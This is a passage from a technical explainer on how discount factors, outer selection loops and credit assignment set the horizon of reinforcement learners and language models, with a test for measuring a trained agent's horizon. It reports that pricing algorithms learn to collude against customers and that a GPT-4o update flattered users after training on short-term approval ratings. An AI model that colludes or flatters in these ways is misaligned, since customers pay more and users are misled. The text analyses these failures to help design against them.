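Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. With γ = 0, they almost always learned to defect, as intended. The previous action affects each reward, but the policy chooses the current action independently of the previous one, so this effect makes the updates noisier without favouring cooperation.

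### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and copies the successful ones. After every T steps, a period called the interval, it does the following:

1. It scores each learner, in this case by the reward on the last step of the interval.
2. It replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including both their policies and settings such as the learning rate.
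3. It makes small random changes to the settings.

The learners still used γ = 0 and the same rewards, but they now often learned to cooperate, provided the population was large enough and the intervals were short. In a larger population, some learner is more likely to be unusually cooperative. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner, while the learners' own updates keep pushing them towards defection.

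To see why copying favours cooperation, suppose a learner cooperates with probability p on every step. Its previous action adds p to its expected reward and its current action subtracts p/2, so the expected reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

This rises with p. The learner's update treats the previous action as fixed, so it reflects only the loss of p/2. A comparison between learners also includes the gain of p, because a cooperative learner usually cooperated on its previous action. The average-reward identity predicts this effect for any γ below 1.

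The comparison can have this effect even if it covers only one step. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation with T = 1, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learners'. They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and change only by copying. Agent 1 then switches to defecting. They describe the first two steps, and the rest of the table follows from the rewards.

| Step | Rewards of agents 1 to 5 | Copying after the step |
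|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of agent 2 and still defects |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of another cooperator |
| 5 | 0, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a copy of another cooperator |
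| 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All five cooperate |

Defection is advantageous only on the first step after cooperation, so it spreads once and then dies out. Whether a lone cooperator spreads among defectors depends on the interval T. It receives −1 on its first step, so with T = 1 the outer loop replaces it immediately. With T = 2, the score comes from its second step, when it receives 0 and the defectors receive −0.5, so the outer loop copies it.

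Other outer loops can have the same effect. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximize total reward over the last T steps, the agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1. Population-based training also changed the behaviour of a learner that only made predictions and had no discount factor. The learner had to predict two random numbers with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them immediately raised the expected squared error by more than 0.25, and made the next prediction easier by removing the randomness from the other number. Population-based training often produced such predictions, while ordinary training almost never did.

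### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues tested whether this could matter in a recommender by simulating one with ten user types and ten article types. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and the simulation put its choice at the top of the page. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

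The experiment compared 20 trials with population-based training to 20 without, each with 20 recommenders. In population-based training, an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps but did not tune any settings. Predictions became accurate sooner with the outer loop, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. With or without it, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

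More accurate recommenders might change their users more just because they choose articles better. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their users more than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low.

The simulation shows that an outer loop can increase such changes, but not how large the effect would be on a real site. Its rules guarantee that recommendations change users. The results also held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the mix changed faster than individual users' interests did.

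### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, as often as every step. In the game, each learner then plays against the last action of the learner that previously occupied its copy. Cooperating still lowers a learner's own reward by 0.5, but the gain of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy. A cooperator therefore scores worse than its competitors, and the outer loop no longer favours it.

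Context swapping requires more learners than there are steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next scoring. The copies must also not affect one another. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, and it also worked in the prediction task. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and T = 1, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

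In the recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training. Without that outer loop, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies develop different audiences, so the best recommendation for one audience may be wrong for another. The method works best when the copies stay interchangeable, which is least likely when the learners' actions have large lasting effects.

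### Cooperation without an outer loop

Some agents with γ = 0 cooperated even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained these agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0, the estimate for an action was the average of the rewards the agent had received after choosing it. The agent chose at random on 10% of steps and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

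The effect was less common than that proportion suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated. Each agent began with cooperation as its previous action and one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −0.5. Without this starting point, the agents always learned to defect. When agents did learn to cooperate, the cooperation lasted throughout runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues did not prove that it would last forever.

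The reward table shows how this can happen. An agent that usually cooperates does so on 95% of steps, since half of its random choices are also cooperative. It earns an average of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 when it cooperates. The table gives the other averages, calculated the same way.

| Agent's usual action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
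| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Each for half the time, all data combined | −0.095 | −0.405 |

In each of the first two rows, defecting is better by 0.5. Successive actions are independent under a fixed policy, so the previous action is equally likely to have been cooperation whether the agent now cooperates or defects. The ranking reverses in the last row because the policy changed over time, so most of the data on each action come from periods when the agent usually chose that action. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

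If the agent spends about 94% of the time mostly cooperating and the rest mostly defecting, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting across both periods are equal, at about −0.05. Overall, it cooperates on 89% of steps. This calculation ignores the first step after each switch, but the result is close to what Krueger and colleagues observed in the cooperative runs, where both estimates stayed near −0.07. The balance corrects itself. If the agent cooperates more than this, its occasional defections earn so much that defecting looks better, and it switches to mostly defecting. It then earns −0.5 on most steps, so the estimate for defecting falls and it switches back.

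The averages are also equal when the agent cooperates 6% of the time, but this balance is unstable. Below 6%, defecting looks better to the agent, so it keeps defecting, which helps explain why the starting point mattered. In the runs that ended in defection, the estimates were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the values in the second row of the table.

Context swapping prevented this kind of cooperation in every run because the previous action then came from another learner, not from the agent's own policy.

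### Pricing algorithms and the discount factor

Economists have studied a similar effect because companies increasingly let algorithms set prices. If two competing algorithms learn to keep prices high, customers pay more even though nobody has agreed to fix prices.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learners that each start every round with $2 and choose whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g = 1.8, each earns $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor earns $1.80 and the other earns $3.80. Each player always earns more by keeping the money, but in simulations with a γ of 0.9, the learners often cooperated when g was high.

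These learners alternate between periods when both cooperate and periods when both defect. They have no memory of past moves, so they can't be punishing each other for defecting. When one learner discovers that defecting earns a higher reward, the other soon starts defecting too, and both lower their estimates of defecting's value. They rarely try cooperating during this phase, so their estimates of its value stay high and they soon return to it. As in the game of Krueger and colleagues, each learner estimates an action's value mainly from periods when both learners are choosing it.

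Banchio and Mantegazza find that, with very small learning rates and identical starting estimates, this cooperation disappears once the share of random choices reaches 1 − √((2−g)/g). For g = 1.8 this is about 67%, far above the 10% or less that is usual in such studies. The formula does not contain γ, and their pricing example uses γ = 0. In that example, two firms can each charge 0.5 or 2, and each firm always earns more by charging the low price. From some starting estimates, the firms still settle on the high price. If the learners instead update the estimates for both prices on every step, using the profit that each price would have earned, they always reach the low price.

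Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study memoryless Q-learners in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. They find that cooperation does not last if the learners keep trying every action at random. Even if random choices are very rare, the learners eventually spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome. Without any random choices, any price that both firms charge can persist, whatever the discount factor.

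In the price-competition simulations, the time to reach the competitive outcome rises faster than exponentially with γ. A Q-learner's target for the action it has just tried includes γ times its highest current estimate, so when γ is high, even a bad action receives a high estimate and the learner has to relearn that it is bad.

Xu and Zhao approximate learning by a random walk towards the competitive outcome. Suppose the walk is 50 steps long, and each random trial moves it forward with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.2. By their formula, reaching the competitive outcome takes about 480 trials on average, or about 19 billion if the probabilities are reversed. Raising γ both lengthens the walk and makes backward steps more likely relative to forward ones. Cooperation can therefore seem permanent in a simulation even if it would eventually disappear.

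Xu and Zhao found that cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 in the investment game substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6. They do not report such a drop at higher values of g, where players gain the least from defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts that the discount factor has no effect. The results probably differ from this prediction because the theory assumes very small learning rates.

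A low γ matters more directly when learners remember the previous round, because they can then make cooperation depend on what the other player did. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. A player who defects against this strategy gains once and then suffers a round of mutual defection. If random choices are rare, the strategy can sustain itself when

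γ > (reward for defecting alone − reward for mutual cooperation) / (reward for mutual cooperation − reward for mutual defection).

In the investment game, the right-hand side is (2−g)/(2g−2), which is 0.5 for g = 1.5 but only 0.125 for g = 1.8. Setting γ = 0 rules this strategy out, but a small positive γ may not. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, find that learners with memory can spend most of their time cooperating even if they never stop exploring through random choices.

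These studies support lowering γ to make cooperation less common and less durable, but doing so doesn't guarantee that learners won't cooperate. Memoryless learners with γ = 0 can still cooperate for a long time if they explore too little. The way they explore also matters. Xu and Zhao cite work by Dolgopolov showing that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can persist in the long run if learners try an action less often the worse they think it is. None of these results covers an outer loop, which can favour cooperation even if each learner's own updates work against it.

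Cooperation also does not show that a learner looks ahead. The memoryless Q-learners in these studies store only one number for each action and have no model of what happens next. Their behaviour serves long-term reward because of how they gathered their data, and might not in another environment.

### Checking a training pipeline

A designer who sets γ = 0 should also check how the team chooses between models, how it tunes their settings and where later training data come from.

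**Model selection.** Companies that choose between model versions by the revenue each earns in live tests can also favour long-term behaviour. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) models firms that add a fixed bonus to some of a Q-learner's actions and keep the bonus that earns the most in the long run. The firms choose independently, but the chosen bonuses can strongly increase collusion.

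The team can select for immediate reward by starting every candidate from the same set of states and scoring only one action. In Krueger and colleagues' game, if the previous action is equally likely to have been cooperation or defection, defecting earns an average of 0 and cooperating earns −0.5, so the defector wins, as it should when γ = 0.

**Hyperparameter search.** Population-based training is an especially strong form of selection because it repeatedly copies the policies themselves during training. A search that only chooses settings, such as the learning rate, has less influence but may still favour long-term behaviour. In the game, some policies start out cooperative by chance, and a low learning rate would preserve that cooperation for longer. A search that scores total reward might therefore choose a rate at which the agent barely learns. The team should record how many candidates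 it compared, how often it selected among them and over how many steps it scored them. Manual tuning is also a form of selection, although it usually involves fewer candidates.

When a system is retrained on its own data, a log that combines several versions of the system can reverse the ranking of actions, as in the Q-learning example. Suppose one version cooperates 95% of the time, another defects 95% of the time, and each supplies half the log. In the combined log, cooperating looks better by 0.31, although defecting is better by 0.5 within each version's data. The team can compare actions separately within each version's data, or use inverse-propensity weights, which give estimates of −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting and so recover the correct difference of 0.5. As with recommenders that retrain on their own logs, neither method undoes changes that earlier versions made to the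 users or the environment.

The team can also run the whole pipeline on the game, including selection, tuning and retraining, then repeat it with each step turned off. If the agents mostly cooperate only when a particular step is on, that step is reintroducing long-term reward. Defection in every run is weaker evidence of a short horizon, because context swapping worked in the game but failed in the recommender.

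## Setting the horizon when training language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Setting γ = 0 can have very different effects depending on whether the next reward follows the next token, the next response or the end of a long task. The designer therefore has to define a step before choosing γ.

### Tokens, turns and whole tasks

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe the usual choices for what counts as one action in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language models. An action can be a single token, a whole response, or a whole interaction in which the model writes many responses, called turns, and uses tools such as a search engine.

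Suppose an agent completes a task in ten turns of 200 tokens each and receives one reward at the end.

| What counts as a step | Steps in the task | Weight of the reward at the first step, γ = 0.99 | Tokens that get credit with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,000 | 0.000000002 | The last one |
| Turn | 10 | 0.91 | The last 200 |
| Whole interaction | 1 | 1 | All 2,000 |

In the running example, if one action covers a whole path, going left earns 1 and going right earns 2, with no delay between the action and its reward. A bandit learner with γ = 0 then goes right. We therefore can't infer much about a language model's horizon from the fact that it was trained on a bandit problem unless we know how much text one action covers.

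### Human feedback as a bandit problem

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example of a bandit formulation for responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model received a random prompt and wrote one response, and the episode ended once the reward model had scored it. This objective gives no weight to what the user writes next, although a contractor may have preferred a response because it would help later in the conversation.

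Inside the response, the problem has as many steps as there are tokens. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model with PPO and a critic, without discounting. They also subtracted a penalty at each token for moving away from the model they had started with. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties add up to a single penalty on the whole response:

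r(x, y) − β Σₜ log[π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)] = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y₍<ₜ₎ is the tokens before yₜ, π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, the objective is the same whether the whole response is treated as a single action or each token is treated as a separate action.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the bandit view is attractive because the learner doesn't need to explore how its actions change the state, since the next state is always the old text plus the new token. The drawback is that a single reward for the whole response doesn't show which part was responsible for it.

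REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) build on the bandit view and need no critic. They sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, RLOO gives the correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33, while GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58.

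In the standard versions, every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so the first token receives full credit for a reward that may arrive thousands of tokens later. The horizon therefore covers the whole response, even though the code may contain neither a discount factor nor a value estimate, the usual signs of a long horizon.

### Why γ is usually 1

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. A response always ends, so the return stays finite without discounting. If the only reward comes at the end of a response of T tokens, its weight in the return at token t is γᵀ⁻ᵗ. The table shows these weights for a response of 2,000 tokens.

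| γ per token | First token | Token 1,000 | Token 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.000000002 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If every response had 2,000 tokens and the only reward came at the end, discounting would not change which response is best, because it would multiply every reward by the same factor. But at γ = 0.99, the early tokens would get almost no training signal, even though they may determine how the model approaches a problem. A penalty at each token for departing from the original model makes this worse. At the first token, the final reward would be multiplied by about 2 billionths, while the penalties on the next few tokens would count almost in full, so the best policy there would be to stay very close to the original model.

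When responses differ in length, γ also penalizes extra tokens. Suppose a longer chain of reasoning doubles the chance of a correct answer. It raises the expected discounted return, measured from the first token, only if it adds fewer tokens than the half-life, which is 69 tokens for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999.

Noise, the most common practical reason for discounting, is also less of a problem when a language model is rewarded only for its final answer. The return is then a single number, whereas in a video game or robot simulation it is the sum of many noisy rewards. By contrast, *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to decide where to divide text into tokens, with rewards arriving throughout the sequence. Setting γ = 0.99 greatly reduces the variance in this case, because each decision is credited mainly with nearby rewards and one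 sequence provides many nearly independent training signals.

### How λ can hide the final reward

Even with γ = 1, PPO can fail to carry the final reward back to early tokens. Generalized advantage estimation multiplies the TD error from k steps later by λᵏ, and *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual λ of 0.95 leaves a weight of only 0.006 after 100 tokens. As in the running example, only an accurate critic makes up for this.

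Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, a common practice that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, produces a poor critic. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it serves as a critic, its estimates therefore rise as the response gets longer, even if the reasoning is no better than expected. These rises count as positive TD errors and inflate the advantages, most of all for early tokens. In training on competition mathematics, responses became much shorter and scores fell, which they attribute to this bias.

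The corrected PPO makes two changes. Before training the policy, it trains the critic on the rewards earned by responses from the fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a separate, lower λ for the policy's advantages. In shorter runs that limited the model to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GRPO solved 35.8% and the corrected PPO solved 41.9%.

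| λ for the policy, with λ = 1 for the critic | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also report a run without separate values of λ. Its score of 29.4% and two of its other three scores match the last row, so it probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, the result shows that the policy benefits from less noise, not that a low λ harms the critic.

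*VAPO* provides better evidence on that point. It keeps both changes and makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

λ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.99 for 2,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The sum of the weights, 1/(1−λ), is always 5% of the response's length. The table shows the effect of removing each component of the full method in turn.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
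|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Fixed λ for the policy | 45 |
| No separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| No pretraining of the critic | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

According to Yue and colleagues, the drop to 33 occurs because the reward signal decays on its way back through the response. The adaptive λ does not remove that decay for the earliest tokens. For long responses, λˡ is close to e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, whatever the length. This is about the same weight that γ = 0.99 gives the first of 2,000 tokens. The early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, which is why training it well matters so much.

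### Discounting to shorten responses

Long chains of reasoning take time and money, so some developers use discounting to shorten them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ for each token of reasoning. It doesn't discount the reward for correct formatting or count the tokens of the final answer, so the model gains nothing by leaving those out.

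The method assigns the same return to every token in a response. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer gives a return of 0.61 after 500 reasoning tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. This encourages shorter responses without giving early tokens less credit than later ones.

Combining such a discount with GRPO can favor short responses more strongly than one would expect from γ. In a group of just two correct responses with different lengths, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter one an advantage of 1 and the longer one −1. Apart from the effect of a small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator, this is true whether their rewards are 0.61 and 0.37 or 0.9995 and 0.9990. On easy prompts, where every response is correct, the model therefore learns only from differences in length.

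Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, discounted by step when it trained a research agent that takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), step i of a correct attempt with T steps receives

r × γᵀ⁻ⁱ,

where r is the reward for the outcome. Moonshot AI does not give the value of γ. With γ = 0.95, for example, the first step of a correct attempt would get 0.63 if the attempt took 10 steps and 0.32 if it took 23.

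The decay applies only to correct attempts. If wrong answers earned a negative reward, such as the −1 in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, discounting them too would let the agent reduce the penalty by taking longer to fail. Moonshot AI also let the agent discard documents it no longer needed, which led to 30% more steps in an early test. The agent could therefore work for longer when the task required it, even though the discount favoured short attempts.

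In a guessing game, discounting led to a better strategy. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which never needs more than six guesses. Without discounting, a win after 20 guesses earns the same reward as a win after five. With lower values of γ, the model took fewer turns, closer to the number binary search needs. Teams that use GRPO on whole interactions can't get this effect from γ, so they often tune the maximum number of turns instead.

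Some discounts on tokens leave early tokens with nearly full credit for the final reward and reduce how much the model learns from late ones. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) multiplies the weight of each token's update by a factor that shrinks from the start of the response onwards, and shrinks faster where next-token entropy is higher. This factor resembles the weight γᵗ that most actor-critic code omits.

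### Discounting in long agent tasks

Discounting per turn can still cause problems in long tasks, even though it seems mild compared with discounting per token. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested per-turn discounting on AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated phone apps to carry out a request and automatic checks decide whether it has succeeded. One request is to change the time of a wake-up alarm and switch off two other alarms, and each of these changes has its own check.

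One method runs the checks after every turn instead of only at the end. The reward for each turn is 0.5 times the change in the fraction of checks passed, plus 1 for complete success. In the alarm task, the agent earns 0.17 for each alarm it sets correctly and loses 0.17 for turning an alarm back on.

Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes with γ = 0.95 and γ = 1 per turn. They did the same with GiGPO, an existing method that compares turns from different attempts when those attempts have passed the same checks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

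| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

With γ = 0.95, the largest model did worse than the smallest under both methods. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the largest model under discounted ProCredit, but the 13-point loss is much larger.

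Discounting mainly made the agents stop sooner. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the shortest one almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. Attempts under discounted ProCredit were 9% shorter than under GRPO for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the mid-sized one. Most of the lost successes were on medium and hard tasks, where the agent needed the turns it had learned to skip.

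This is consistent with the guessing game result because the quickest strategy there is also reliable, whereas an agent that skips a lookup in AppWorld may change the wrong setting. The damage from discounting also depends on how training handles tasks that the agent already completes every time, since discounting rewards only brevity on those tasks.

The results are weaker evidence about whether γ limits an agent's horizon. ProCredit sums two advantage terms for each turn. The first uses the discounted return from that turn onwards, and the second compares the total scores of whole attempts and doesn't contain γ. In the alarm example, with one successful attempt and two failures, the second term gives every turn of the successful attempt an advantage of 1.13. Setting γ = 0 would not change that term, so the first turn would still get credit for the final outcome.

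Researchers still disagree about whether to discount by turn. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends it so that credit reflects the order of the turns. *ProCredit* cites *GEM* in support of γ = 1 with group-based methods, but *GEM* describes the fixed γ as a weakness of GRPO.

Developers also shorten the horizon of agent training by cutting episodes off early, which saves computation. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) argues that this is one reason training on final outcomes has seemed to reach a limit in long tasks. An agent that never finishes a long attempt in training gets little practice at recovering from its mistakes. The paper also attributes the apparent limit to the removal of hard tasks and the small number of attempts per task.

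Outcome rewards remain common in 2026. Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes three companies that all use them. This alone does not show which discount factors they use, since Kimi-Researcher combined an outcome reward with a decay.

### Rewards for later turns in a conversation

A chat model that learns from ratings of single responses has a horizon of one turn. Suppose a user asks for help with a document without stating its purpose. A full draft may get a better rating than a question about the purpose, even if the question would lead to a better document two turns later. This matches the running example, with the draft on the left and the question on the right.

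*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a response by how simulated continuations of the conversation turn out, with a second language model playing the user. Wu and colleagues report 18.5% better task performance than their baselines on average. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced REFUEL, which also learns from what follows a response. It compares two continuations of the same conversation and trains the model to predict the difference in their later rewards. In long conversations with a simulated user, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. Real users may react differently from a simulated one, so the human study of *CollabLLM* is stronger evidence that longer horizons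 help people.

Both methods still update one response at a time, but, like the podcast scores at Spotify, their scores reach well beyond that one choice.

A short horizon can also do harm, because a reward for immediate approval can favour responses that please users now but serve them badly later. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A later post explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once,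 the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Limiting an agent to one turn

A designer who wants an agent to ignore the later effects of each turn can treat the turn as a bandit problem with the earlier conversation as context. The designer restores the same conversation and tool state several times, samples a response each time, and scores each response before the next turn begins. GRPO or RLOO can then compare the scores. Within the turn, γ stays at 1 so that the first token gets as much credit as the last.

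A one-turn horizon requires much less computation than estimating long-term returns in the same way. Liu and colleagues reject GRPO for separate turns because it would need several complete continuations from every turn, and each continuation would branch again. Eight branches at each of ten turns would make about a billion paths. With a one-turn horizon, the designer samples eight responses at each turn and continues from one of them, which takes only 80 responses in all.

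The harder part is finding a reward that is available immediately. Checks like those in *ProCredit* can provide one, but in the alarm task, reading the list of alarms passes no check. Reading the list therefore earns no reward under a one-turn horizon, so the agent has no incentive to do it before making changes. An overseer's approval can provide the missing reward, as in MONA's experiments with language models, provided that the overseer doesn't wait to see whether the task succeeds.

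## Measuring the horizon a trained agent acts on

A designer who has set γ to 0.9, or limited an agent to one turn, still has to test whether the trained agent behaves accordingly. One method is to offer the agent a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, lengthen the delay until it takes the small one, and compare that delay with the one γ predicts.

### The delay-switch test

The running example becomes such a test if the designer varies the length of the right branch:

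1. Calculate the predicted switch. By the reversal rule, an agent offered r now or R after k steps should wait if k < ln(R/r)/(−ln γ).
2. Freeze the policy so that it can't learn during the test. The agent must be able to observe the delay and the sizes of the rewards.
3. Offer the choice at every delay from zero to well past the predicted switch, several times each and in random order. Swap the two sides in half the trials, in case the agent simply prefers one side.
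4. Record how often the agent waits at each delay, and find where this falls below half.

With rewards of 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is ln 2/(−ln 0.9) ≈ 6.58 steps, so the agent should wait six steps for the larger reward but not seven.

| Delay of the reward of 2 | Discounted value | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2 | The 2 |
| 5 steps | 1.18 | The 2 |
| 6 steps | 1.06 | The 2 |
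| 7 steps | 0.96 | The 1 |
| 8 steps | 0.86 | The 1 |

The trials with no delay check that the agent can recognize the larger reward. The two options are almost equally good near the switch, so an agent that accepts up to 10% less than the best value could choose either one at six or seven steps, but it should still wait at five and refuse at eight. A switch one step early or late is therefore weak evidence of a different horizon.

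The episode should end after either reward, or both branches should take equally long. Otherwise, an agent that can restart immediately after taking the reward of 1 earns 1 per step, while waiting through a delay of six steps for the reward of 2 earns only 2 in seven steps. A far-sighted agent would then take the small reward every time and look short-sighted.

If the agent discounts geometrically, a switch between six and seven steps implies that γ is between 0.891 and 0.906. Other kinds of discounting can produce the same switch, so the designer should repeat the test with different rewards. The table shows the longest delay that each of three agents accepts when the alternative is a reward of 1 now.

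| Larger reward | γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, κ = 0.152 | Undiscounted seven-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| 3 | 10 steps | 13 steps | 6 steps |
| 10 | 21 steps | 59 steps | 6 steps |

The three agents are indistinguishable with a reward of 2 but very different with a reward of 10. If the agent discounts geometrically, the three switches together narrow γ to between 0.896 and 0.901.

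### Explaining an early or late switch

A late switch may mean that long-term value has entered through one of the routes described earlier, such as an old critic, a reward that includes a forecast, or selection between learners. For example, suppose the agent uses one-step targets at γ = 0.9 with a frozen critic trained at γ = 0.99. A reward of 2 after k steps is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, and the agent waits up to 59 steps instead of six. To check for an old critic, the designer can retrain the value estimates from scratch with the intended γ, update the policy and repeat the test. If the switch moves back to between six and seven steps, the old estimates caused the delay.

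The agent may also wait out of habit. If every delay in training was six steps or shorter, always waiting was the best policy, and the agent may keep waiting when the delay is 20 steps. To test for this, the designer can raise the immediate reward to 3, which makes waiting for the delayed reward of 2 wrong at any γ. An agent that still waits is not comparing the rewards. The designer should also compare familiar delays and layouts with new ones. If the agent switches correctly in familiar states but not in unfamiliar ones, it has probably misjudged the new situation, and the result is weak evidence about its discounting.

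The switch can disappear if the agent cannot observe how long it must wait. Suppose it trained on delays of 1 to 12 steps, all equally common, without seeing which one applied. Waiting would be worth 1.08 on average, so the agent would learn to wait even when the delay was 12 steps. The control is to retrain the agent with the delay, and the remaining time if there is a deadline, added to its observations.

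An early switch often has a more ordinary cause. The late reward's value may not yet have propagated back along the longer branches, in which case further training moves the switch later. The designer may also have counted a risk twice, once in the discount factor and again by ending training episodes at random. If episodes also end with a 10% chance after every step, the agent switches between three and four steps.

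If the agent switches where the rule predicts, its policy ranks the tested rewards in the same order as the objective, at least in the tested situations. It may behave differently in other states or with much larger rewards. The test also doesn't show what the agent would learn from further training, which is why Krueger and colleagues' cooperation test runs the whole training process.

### Inferring γ from a whole policy

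According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences and try to infer it from choices, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. In *What is your discount factor?* (2024), Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi try to infer the discount factor of an agent in a Markov decision process. Given the agent's complete policy, they look for every γ at which that policy is optimal.

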